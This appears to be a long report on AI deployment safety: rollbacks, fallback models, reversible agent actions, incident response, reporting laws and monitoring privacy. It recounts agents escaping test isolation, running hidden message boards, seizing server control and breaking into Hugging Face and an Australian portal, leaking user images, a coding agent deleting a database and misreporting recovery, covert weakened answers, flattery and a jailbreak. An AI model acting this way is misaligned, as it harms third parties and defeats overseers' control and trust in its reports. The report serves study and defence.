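An old version lacks whatever its successor fixed. If OpenAI returned to a model as old as GPT-5.1, for example, attackers could again use a method that had mostly stopped working by GPT-5.6 Sol. Operators usually go back only one version, which loses fewer fixes. They can also keep newer filters in place while restoring an older model. This is harder with a probe, because each model version the operator might restore needs its own probe.

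The old version may also contain faults that nobody has noticed. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that some of its servers occasionally dropped the most probable next token, and it added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, and that bug then began to affect users. Rolling back stopped the new failures but could not repair the shortcut, so Anthropic replaced it with an exact method that was slightly less efficient. It warned that some customers might need to adjust their own settings even after this fix.

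Tools may have changed since the old version was in use. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI removed canvas, a separate workspace for writing and code, from its GPT-5.5 models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say paying users could keep using it through older models for a limited time. Once OpenAI has removed a tool completely, a restored model that relies on it will try to use something that no longer exists. Memory causes a similar problem if a new version stores its notes about users in a new format, because the old version may ignore or misread them. The operator can avoid this by keeping the old format until it is confident it will not need to roll back.

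#### Customers who have adapted

A rollback can break work that businesses have finished since the release, because they adjust their prompts to the model and write software that expects its answers in a certain form. OpenAI's *Белешке о издању*, the Serbian edition of its release notes, shows how much can depend on one version. Before OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex on 31 August 2026, customers had to update their workspace defaults, saved settings, managed configurations, custom agents and scheduled tasks. They had a month's notice of that change, but a rollback may come without any.

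Retiring a model also leaves fewer versions to roll back to. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary chat on 23 December 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The company can keep the weights after that date, but it will probably use the chips for other models, in which case a rollback would have to wait for hardware.

Ordinary users become attached too. Information Age reports that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, members of an online community for people in relationships with AI models described distress at losing GPT-4o. Many people valued GPT-4o for its agreeable manner. An update that exaggerated this manner had been rolled back in April after only a few days, so few people had time to depend on it. If an operator takes months to recognise a harmful trait, removing it may hurt the users it affected most.

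### Partial measures and weaker models

An operator can often stop the harm by switching off one feature instead of replacing the whole model. OpenAI, for example, removed the link feature that let attackers create workplace agents. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Google withdrew an AI feature from Google Earth after a day and Meta withdrew a photo tool from Instagram after a week. xAI turned off Grok's replies on X while its other services kept running. This approach works best when the failure is confined to one feature that users can do without for a while.

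An operator can also limit who can use the model, but it needs a reliable way to tell users apart. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

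Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, argues that it gave access only to routine defensive work and says every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration code. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

#### Sending doubtful requests to a weaker model

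Fable 5 already had a narrower safeguard when Anthropic released it on 9 June. If a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic told the user each time. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, which Axios reports lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones, so an attacker whose request is flagged gets less help than Fable 5 could give. A user whose harmless request is flagged still gets an answer, so a false alarm does less harm than a refusal would. Anthropic could therefore set the classifiers to be more cautious. It could also respond to the Amazon report without retraining Fable 5, by having a new classifier send more requests to Opus 4.8. But if the classifiers miss a dangerous request,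 Fable 5 answers it with its full ability.

The fallback still causes trouble for some users. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology or drug development because so many legitimate requests trigger the classifiers. The classifiers also check files, web results and stored memory, so a user can trigger them without typing anything suspicious. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, and the original request may then trigger another switch.

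Developers who use Fable 5 through the API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a success code along with a reason for stopping. Software that checks only the success code will treat the block as a normal reply.

Fallback also depends on routing, which can fail. The day after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the switch between models had been broken for part of the previous day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fallback also does little against a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which could appear in almost any conversation. OpenAI would have had to send nearly every request to the older model, which amounts to a full rollback.

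At first, Fable 5 responded to requests about developing advanced language models by giving less effective help without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised within two days of launch and said it would switch visibly to Opus 4.8 for these requests too. Willison quotes the company's explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner. Hidden safeguards also make real faults harder to find. Anthropic relied on users' complaints to discover its faults in 2025 and 2026, and it would learn less from them if it were also secretly weakening some answers.

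## What does a rollback leave undone?

A rollback changes what a system does next, but it cannot undo what the bad version has already sent, spent, deleted or revealed. If a chatbot has given poor answers for a few days, there may be little to repair beyond the rollback itself, but an agent can cause several kinds of lasting harm.

### Harms that outlast the rollback

| Harm | What remains afterwards | What can still help |
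|---|---|---|
| Leaked data | Copies on other people's machines | Deletion by the hosts, new passwords |
| Sent messages | Recipients who have read or acted on them | A correction |
| Payments | Money in somebody else's account | A recall through the bank, if the money is still there |
| Deleted files | A gap, unless a copy exists | Backups |
| Dangerous knowledge | A user who has the instructions | Very little |
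| Intrusions into other systems | Stolen credentials, hidden accounts, altered files | A clean-up by the victim, who first has to know |

An operator with a good backup can restore deleted files alone, but it needs a bank's help to recover a payment and another company's cooperation to clear an intruder out of that company's network. If an agent publishes a password, the owner can make the leaked copy useless by changing the password, but a leaked medical record stays sensitive for decades.

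Lost data can sometimes be recovered even when an agent reports that it can't. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, wrote that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database and told him a rollback would not work. The rollback worked when he tried it. Operators should check their own backups rather than rely on the agent that caused the problem.

### Making an agent's actions reversible

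In *GoEX* (2024), an early design for reversible agents, Patil, Zhang and colleagues propose that people judge an agent's action after seeing its result, which is often easier than reading code and predicting what it will do. Judging afterward is safe only if the user can reverse the action or the action could not have done much damage. The design therefore combines an undo function with limits on what the agent can reach.

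An undo log records each action with the action that would reverse it. Suppose an agent creates a folder, moves 40 invoices into it and emails the accountant a link. The log pairs "create folder" with "delete folder" and "move invoices in" with "move invoices out". To undo the work, software runs the reversing actions from last to first, because deleting the folder first would delete the invoices too.

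The email cannot be unsent, so the accountant keeps a link that no longer works. If the accountant has corrected an invoice in the meantime, restoring the agent's saved copy would erase the correction. Undoing an action therefore works best soon after it happens. The log must also be somewhere the agent cannot alter it.

For actions that nobody can reverse, the operator can delay the commitment. The agent prepares an email or payment, and the system holds it for a set time before releasing it. If the fault lasts longer than the delay, the number of bad actions that still get out is:

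**bad actions per hour × (hours to notice and stop the fault − hours of delay)**

If a faulty agent writes 200 wrong emails an hour and the operator stops it after three hours, holding each email for half an hour before sending it reduces the number sent from 600 to 500. A three-hour delay would stop all 600, but every correct email would also arrive three hours late. A payroll file can wait overnight, but a reply to a customer usually can't. No practical delay would help with a fault that takes four days to notice, like the missed nut allergy in the imaginary update.

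Limited credentials cap the loss from a fault even when nobody notices it. For example, an agent's credential might expire after an hour, open only one mailbox and allow $50 of spending. Giving each agent its own credential also lets responders cut off one agent without stopping the rest and see which agent did what.

Products in use in 2026 offer parts of this. Claude Code saves checkpoints as Claude edits files, and a user can return the code, the conversation or both to an earlier point. The checkpoints do not cover files that Claude changes by running operating system commands. OpenAI uses a form of delayed commitment with GPT-6 Astra. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the agent continues, but a task running through the API stops.

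### The stages of incident response

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts incident response from fields such as cybersecurity to advanced AI models. It describes corrections ranging from restricting particular users or features to shutting a model down. It advises developers to keep control over access to their models and to agree with customers beforehand that such corrections are allowed. The proposal does not cover models with published weights.

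The more recent *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, adapts the usual stages of computer security work to threats such as prompt injection and poisoned data. Frameworks name and divide the stages differently, but the work is much the same. Suppose an office assistant has been emailing invoices to the wrong customers since a release that morning.

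1. The engineer on duty confirms the fault by finding misdirected invoices in the logs and reproducing the error with test accounts.
2. The engineer ranks its severity. Private data is leaving and the number of victims is growing, so the incident gets the top level, which authorises the engineer to stop the service.
3. To contain the harm, the engineer switches off the email tool and cancels the assistant's credential, without waiting to learn the cause.
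4. The team preserves the logs, including the model version, system prompt and every tool call. It does this before the repair, because reinstalling a server can destroy evidence.
5. The team repairs the system. It rolls back the release, deletes unsent emails and looks for other traces, such as wrong addresses in the assistant's memory.
6. The operator notifies the customers whose invoices leaked, the people who received them and any authority the law names.
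7. The team reviews the incident in a postmortem and checks later that somebody has made the changes it recommended.

These stages overlap in practice. A customer whose bank details have leaked needs to know at once, even if the repair will take another week.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running OpenAI's models were taking an internal test when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so there was no public release to roll back. The damage happened during testing, when an operator is still finding out what a model can do.

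OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that protect its public products, so as to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolated virtual computers to contain the agents. Those computers could still reach an internal server that supplied software packages. Agents used this server to leave messages for one another and, through previously unknown flaws, to reach the internet.

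The agents were mostly looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the improvised message board were among those 198. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, also describes the decisions its staff made along the way.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message, asking others for a missing file |
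| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; an internal OpenAI team notices at about this time |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to the test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the package server |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and build a new message board |
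| 10–13 July | Agents use exposed credentials to break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown party |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The response in June failed at the second stage. Staff had confirmed what was happening, including the message board, but did not rate it serious enough to stop the test. They made that decision two weeks before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. In July, the leaders responsible for the response still did not understand why the messages mattered, even though another team had seen some of them in May.

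#### What the rebuilt server left behind

OpenAI's rebuild of the package server on 5 and 6 July was much like a rollback. Responders saved the old server's storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses. They also wiped the message board as a side effect.

Cleaning the server did not change the model, so it could not remove a habit of unauthorised communication that training had strengthened. The prototype had trained while agents had a message board and unintended internet access, and OpenAI later found that such communication had increased over one of the training runs that contributed to the prototype.

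The agents also left material on the server. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found it and used it to regain administrator control. Restoring an older model would not have prevented this, because the material would still have been on the server.

#### How the victim and the operator found out

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system that uses language models to sort security signals. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from over 17,000 recorded events. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

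On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own connection to the intrusion three days later, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, containing part of the damage before OpenAI knew it was the cause.

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 areas of the server that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models, but it found and stopped one more copy on 29 July. To switch off a model quickly, an operator needs a complete list of where it is running.

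The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, copied part of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face could replace its credentials and repair its servers, but it had to rely on OpenAI to trace and delete the copied code.

#### Would the safeguards on public products have helped?

OpenAI believes the protections the agents lacked would have prevented the incident. In a test built afterwards, models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. The behaviour of unprotected agents in a hacking test is therefore a poor guide to how often customers' agents will compromise infrastructure.

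OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It was not running such monitors on these tests, and extending them is an obvious improvement. But OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would detect a different one. Staff also received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

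#### The pause and the new controls

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place, and continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

The new controls isolate risky work from the internet at two separate layers, so an agent should not be able to get out if only one fails. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation, OpenAI now also requires the model's reasoning to be monitored.

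OpenAI has also changed its severity rules. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Now, if responders receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI also aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of a monitor finding the problem, so an agent could keep running for up to an hour after the problem is found. The company is working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the alert.

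There is some evidence that later models behave better. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the test was modeled on a known incident, and OpenAI had trained Astra with that incident in mind.

Anthropic found evidence that its models had also broken into real systems during evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* adds that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its own hacking tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

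### The disclosures of September 2026

The July incident led OpenAI to search its records for others. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for investigating and disclosing such behaviour, along with six reports covering the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company. Much more serious cases became public in the following ten days.

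#### The Australian government portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a portal run by Services Australia, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). The agent was part of internal work, not a product a customer was using. It obtained public and non-public files but did not reach individuals' medical records. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) describes the case as possibly the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent.

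*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities in September, through a general email address. So detection took between six and eleven weeks. The research organisation Transluce also says it uncovered details of the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September.

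OpenAI apologised six days later. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it should have notified the government promptly and worked with it after finding the breaches. Stopping the agent in June would not have helped Services Australia find out which files the agent had taken. On 2 October OpenAI disclosed a breach of another Australian agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

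#### The leaked images

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it had found 53 cases in which agents had posted images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. The agents came across the images in OpenAI's internal training and testing systems. The users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports that the links were not publicly listed and that OpenAI had persuaded hosts to remove most, but not all, of the images.

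OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. The difference matters to users because the harm from a leaked family photograph is much harder to repair than the harm from a leaked cartoon. Mills doesn't say when the images were posted, so it is unclear how long detection took.

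The review also found that agents had used publicly available keys to read data from the US Census Bureau and had reposted data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*). By then OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations the agents might have affected.

Sam Altman conceded that the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked", and OpenAI expected it to take months more. In late September, around the time it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the company again paused training on its most capable models. A pause prevents new incidents while investigators work, but it does not shorten the wait for people harmed by earlier ones.

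### What "tens of thousands" of incidents counts

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure, which comes from unnamed sources, covers cases where the companies' most advanced models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing a safeguard or trying to avoid a monitor.

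The count includes both failed and successful attempts, in internal tests and in the real world. In some of the tests, staff were trying to make the model misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

It also lacks a denominator, the total number of test runs. A total of 30,000 problems would be one in every ten runs if there were 300,000 runs, but only one in every 1,000 if there were 30 million. Mills' sources say that Anthropic and other companies each carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. In one adversarial experiment, where the task was impossible without escaping the test environment, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 incidents.

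The total also cannot show whether models are getting worse or which company has the bigger problem, since companies that search their records more thoroughly will find more incidents. It does suggest that people cannot investigate every case by hand. If reviewing one incident took an hour, 30,000 would take 15 people about a year. Ranking incidents by severity becomes essential at that scale, and a mistake like the one in June could leave a serious case near the bottom of the list.

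### Reporting duties in December 2026

Two of the main laws on advanced AI models now require developers to report serious incidents, and a third will from January. All three set thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Law | Developers covered | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents", to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
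| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same developers, after amendments | Critical safety incidents, to the state | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, duties since 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |

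The EU's code of practice turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, commit to sending a first report within:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

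The periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. Signatories also promise updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days afterwards. The duty to report applies whether or not a company signs the voluntary code, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, if these lead to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Finally, the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and doesn't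 occur in a test designed to provoke it.

#### Which of the events would count?

The Hugging Face intrusion is the incident most likely to be reportable. It caused no known deaths or injuries and no reported loss near $1 billion, so whether SB 53 covers it depends on the law's definition of deception. Agents forged credentials and got around OpenAI's controls, and ExploitGym was not designed to make them attack OpenAI. But OpenAI could argue that breaking through a barrier is different from deceiving the people who built it, or that the risk was not catastrophic.

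If the incident did count, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered it. The deadline would be 4 August if counted from 20 July, or 12 July if counted from 27 June, when OpenAI's responders identified the message board. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers the day before the earlier deadline.

Under the EU code, OpenAI would have had to report a serious cyberattack to the AI Office by 25 July, five days after it made the connection. The duty may not cover the prototype, which was not on the market, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, but a public statement does not replace that report.

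The Australian breach probably falls outside SB 53, because nobody has reported injuries, losses on that scale or deception of OpenAI. If the EU code covers it, the five days would have started when OpenAI discovered the breach in August. The leaked images would not fall under the California law either. In Europe, they could fall under the 15-day limit if they exposed identifiable people's data in violation of privacy law. The EU's data protection law also gives companies 72 hours to report a leak of personal data to the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

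Most of the "tens of thousands" of incidents would trigger none of these duties, because they caused no known harm and some occurred in tests meant to provoke them. But California requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Those summaries could reveal a pattern across incidents.

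None of the three laws' incident-reporting rules requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its model has broken into. The reports go to authorities in California, New York and Europe, so OpenAI could have met every deadline without telling the Australian government about the break-in to its portal.

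## What does monitoring cost the people monitored?

Monitoring reduces every user's privacy, because an operator has to process what people write and often has to store it. A small number of harmless users lose more than privacy. The model may refuse to help with their work, or they may lose their account or have to explain themselves to the police. Most ways of reducing these harms also make it harder to detect attacks or forecast faults.

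### What an operator keeps, and for how long

A classifier that checks replies while the model writes them needs no stored text. Investigators need much more data, because if somebody reports an attack three weeks after it happened, they have to find the conversations, the account's login addresses and any earlier flags. Replay needs the most, because the new model must receive everything the old one received, including files and tool results if it is an agent.

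OpenAI and Anthropic usually keep text for no more than 30 days unless the customer has chosen to keep it. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* contain the main rules for chats. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and OpenAI's guide for developers contain the main rules for businesses.

| Service | How long the company keeps conversations | Main exceptions |
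|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer if OpenAI has already removed the link to the account, or for security or legal reasons |
| ChatGPT, Temporary Chats | Up to 30 days | Chats that the user decides to save |
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days, in logs for detecting abuse | Approved customers can have their content left out |
| Claude, personal accounts | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to five years without identifying details, if the user allows training; up to two years if flagged |
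| Anthropic's API | Up to 30 days | Customers with a no-retention agreement; up to two years if flagged |

Thirty-day retention is short for some attacks. The activist who used stolen keys to attack European political parties was active for a month, so if an investigation had begun on the last day, the earliest exchanges would have been about to be deleted. If a false memory does nothing for six weeks, the record of the conversation that planted it may be gone by the time the harm appears.

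Anthropic keeps conversations much longer if they are flagged, even automatically. It keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Over two years, the imaginary monitor that wrongly flagged 4,991 harmless exchanges a day would accumulate about 3.6 million of them, along with about 6,600 exchanges from real attacks.

Courts and police can demand whatever a company has stored. In the copyright case between The New York Times and OpenAI, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data in 62 cases, covering 84 accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 such requests for the first half of 2026. This is a very small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but it almost doubled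 in six months.

### Who reads a flagged conversation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that when an automatic system flags a conversation, trained reviewers read the flagged exchange and the conversation around it, and look at any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. One flagged message can therefore lead a stranger to read much else that the user wrote. OpenAI limits what reviewers can access, has them work on secure systems and binds them to confidentiality. It does not say how many reviewers there are or how many conversations they read.

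Reviewers need to read the surrounding conversation because a classifier may not be able to tell a threat from a line in a novel. Reading less of it would protect privacy, but reviewers would misjudge more harmless people. Parents who link their account to a teenager's cannot read the teenager's chats, though OpenAI may notify them if its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress.

### Customers who have contracted for no retention

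Some businesses, such as hospitals and law firms, cannot let a supplier store their clients' information. OpenAI and Anthropic offer these customers zero data retention, which means the company does not keep their prompts and replies. OpenAI has to approve each customer first. Even for approved customers, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material and has people review them, because US law requires companies to report apparent abuse material.

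Zero-retention agreements are not always available for the strongest models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires businesses to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. In August 2026, OpenAI announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which it planned to start introducing in September. The system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal instead of the customer's data.

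OpenAI still learns from the signal that a particular kind of misuse may be happening at a particular customer. It cannot read the conversation to check for a false alarm, so it has to ask the customer or act on the signal alone. The designers of such a system also have to know what to look for. When investigators learn of a new method of attack, they can search 30 days of stored logs for earlier uses of it, which is impossible if no logs were kept.

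### The users missing from OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI's deployment simulation shows how privacy can limit a safety test. In the main study, Williams and colleagues left out business traffic, Codex, Temporary Chats, staff conversations, and the chats of people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They warn that their estimates best represent the traffic they included.

These exclusions respect what users were told. OpenAI may keep a Temporary Chat for safety purposes but does not use it to improve models unless the user saves it. But people may choose a Temporary Chat because the subject is sensitive, such as an illness or a debt. If a new model handles those subjects worse, a forecast based on ordinary chats could miss most of the change.

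Suppose 70% of conversations are eligible for replay, and a fault affects 2 in every 100,000 of them. Among the other 30%, it affects 20 in every 100,000. The rate across all conversations is:

**(0.7 × 2) + (0.3 × 20) = 7.4 per 100,000**

The simulation would forecast 2, which is too low by a factor of almost four. Replaying ten times as many eligible chats would only make the operator more confident in the wrong number.

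An operator could ask excluded customers to volunteer, but the volunteers might differ from those who declined. It could also replay its own staff's coding tasks, as OpenAI did. This avoids using customers' traffic, but people who build language models probably give an agent different work than an accountant or a small shop would. After release, the operator can run its graders on some of the excluded traffic as it arrives and keep only the counts. This would show whether the forecast holds for those users, but too late to prevent the first failures.

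### What privacy-preserving analysis still reveals

Removing names and other identifying details, as Williams and colleagues did, does not always hide a person's identity. A chat about the only midwife on a small island identifies her without naming her, and a user's job, town and diagnosis may together fit only one person.

Removing the link between a conversation and an account can also take away the user's control over it. When someone deletes an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion unless the company has already separated the text from the account. Without the link, monitors also can't compare accounts, which is how they expose many fraud networks.

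Williams and colleagues also published only overall rates, which protects people well in large groups. A rate calculated from 1.3 million conversations reveals practically nothing about any one of them. Small groups are riskier. If an employer receives weekly counts of what its staff discuss, and the first question about addiction appears in the week a new colleague starts, people can guess who asked. The operator still had to process every conversation to produce the total.

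Anthropic's Clio gives analysts summaries in place of conversations, but a summary may still contain a detail that identifies someone. Even a summary that identifies no individual can expose a group. For example, "workers at a mine planning a strike" would interest the mine's owner. If a group of conversations looks like an attack, somebody has to open the originals to confirm it, so people still read some conversations, though fewer than they would without summaries.

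### When should an operator tell the police?

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 other people were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and not told the police.

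OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). An automatic system detected the account, and people then reviewed it to decide whether to ban it and whether to make a referral. They did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI's rules required for a referral. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it.

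The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. She used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. Banning someone without telling anyone else may reduce safety, because the operator can no longer watch a person it considers dangerous and nobody else takes over.

#### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI had begun revising its rules several months earlier with experts in mental health, behaviour and policing, so the shooting did not prompt every change. Reviewers no longer need a user to mention a target, a means and a time before they refer a case. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds in its automatic systems. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the June account under the revised rules.

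The risk must still be imminent and credible, but the shooting came eight months after the ban. If the June account would now qualify, OpenAI must be reading "imminent" more broadly than before. Outsiders cannot judge how much more broadly without seeing the chats. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company would not give the chats to the provincial government.

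Sam Altman apologised for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW. In September the province and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in California. The case centres on a duty to warn, which no court has applied to an AI company, as Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

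#### The arguments over earlier referral

Supporters of earlier referral argue that the possible losses are so unequal that an operator should accept many needless reports to prevent one massacre. The police may also know things the operator cannot, such as whether the person owns a gun or has threatened someone before. A rough rule for the decision is:

**refer if *p* × harm prevented > (1 − *p*) × harm of a needless referral**

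Here *p* is the chance that telling the police will stop an attack. If preventing one attack is worth 1,000 needless police visits, the operator should refer any case where *p* is above about one in 1,000. But *p* is lower than the chance that the user is dangerous, because the police may find nothing they can act on. Nobody knows whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting.

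Opponents of earlier referral point to its possible harms. At that threshold, police might visit up to 999 people for every attack prevented. OpenAI has argued that unannounced officers could distress a young person, although it had an interest in defending its decision. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may stop mentioning them to a chatbot that could have directed them to help. Police who receive hundreds of unfounded reports may give less attention to a serious one. In some countries, the police are a danger to users who write angrily about an official.

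The case for referral to the police is strongest when trained reviewers have read the conversations and found them serious enough to ban the account and debate internally whether to contact the police, as happened with the Tumbler Ridge account. Referring those cases adds far fewer needless police visits than acting on automatic flags would.

OpenAI now refers more than 200 cases a quarter to law enforcement (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company says these referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it has not said how many led to charges or how the total compares with earlier quarters. If one referral in 1,000 prevented an attack, 200 a quarter would prevent about one attack every 15 months.

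In one case OpenAI cites, the company passed information to the FBI, and Brazilian police then arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Someone who reads only the user's messages could easily mistake a story or a joke for a plan, so operators should send the replies too.

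### Refusals, bans and appeals

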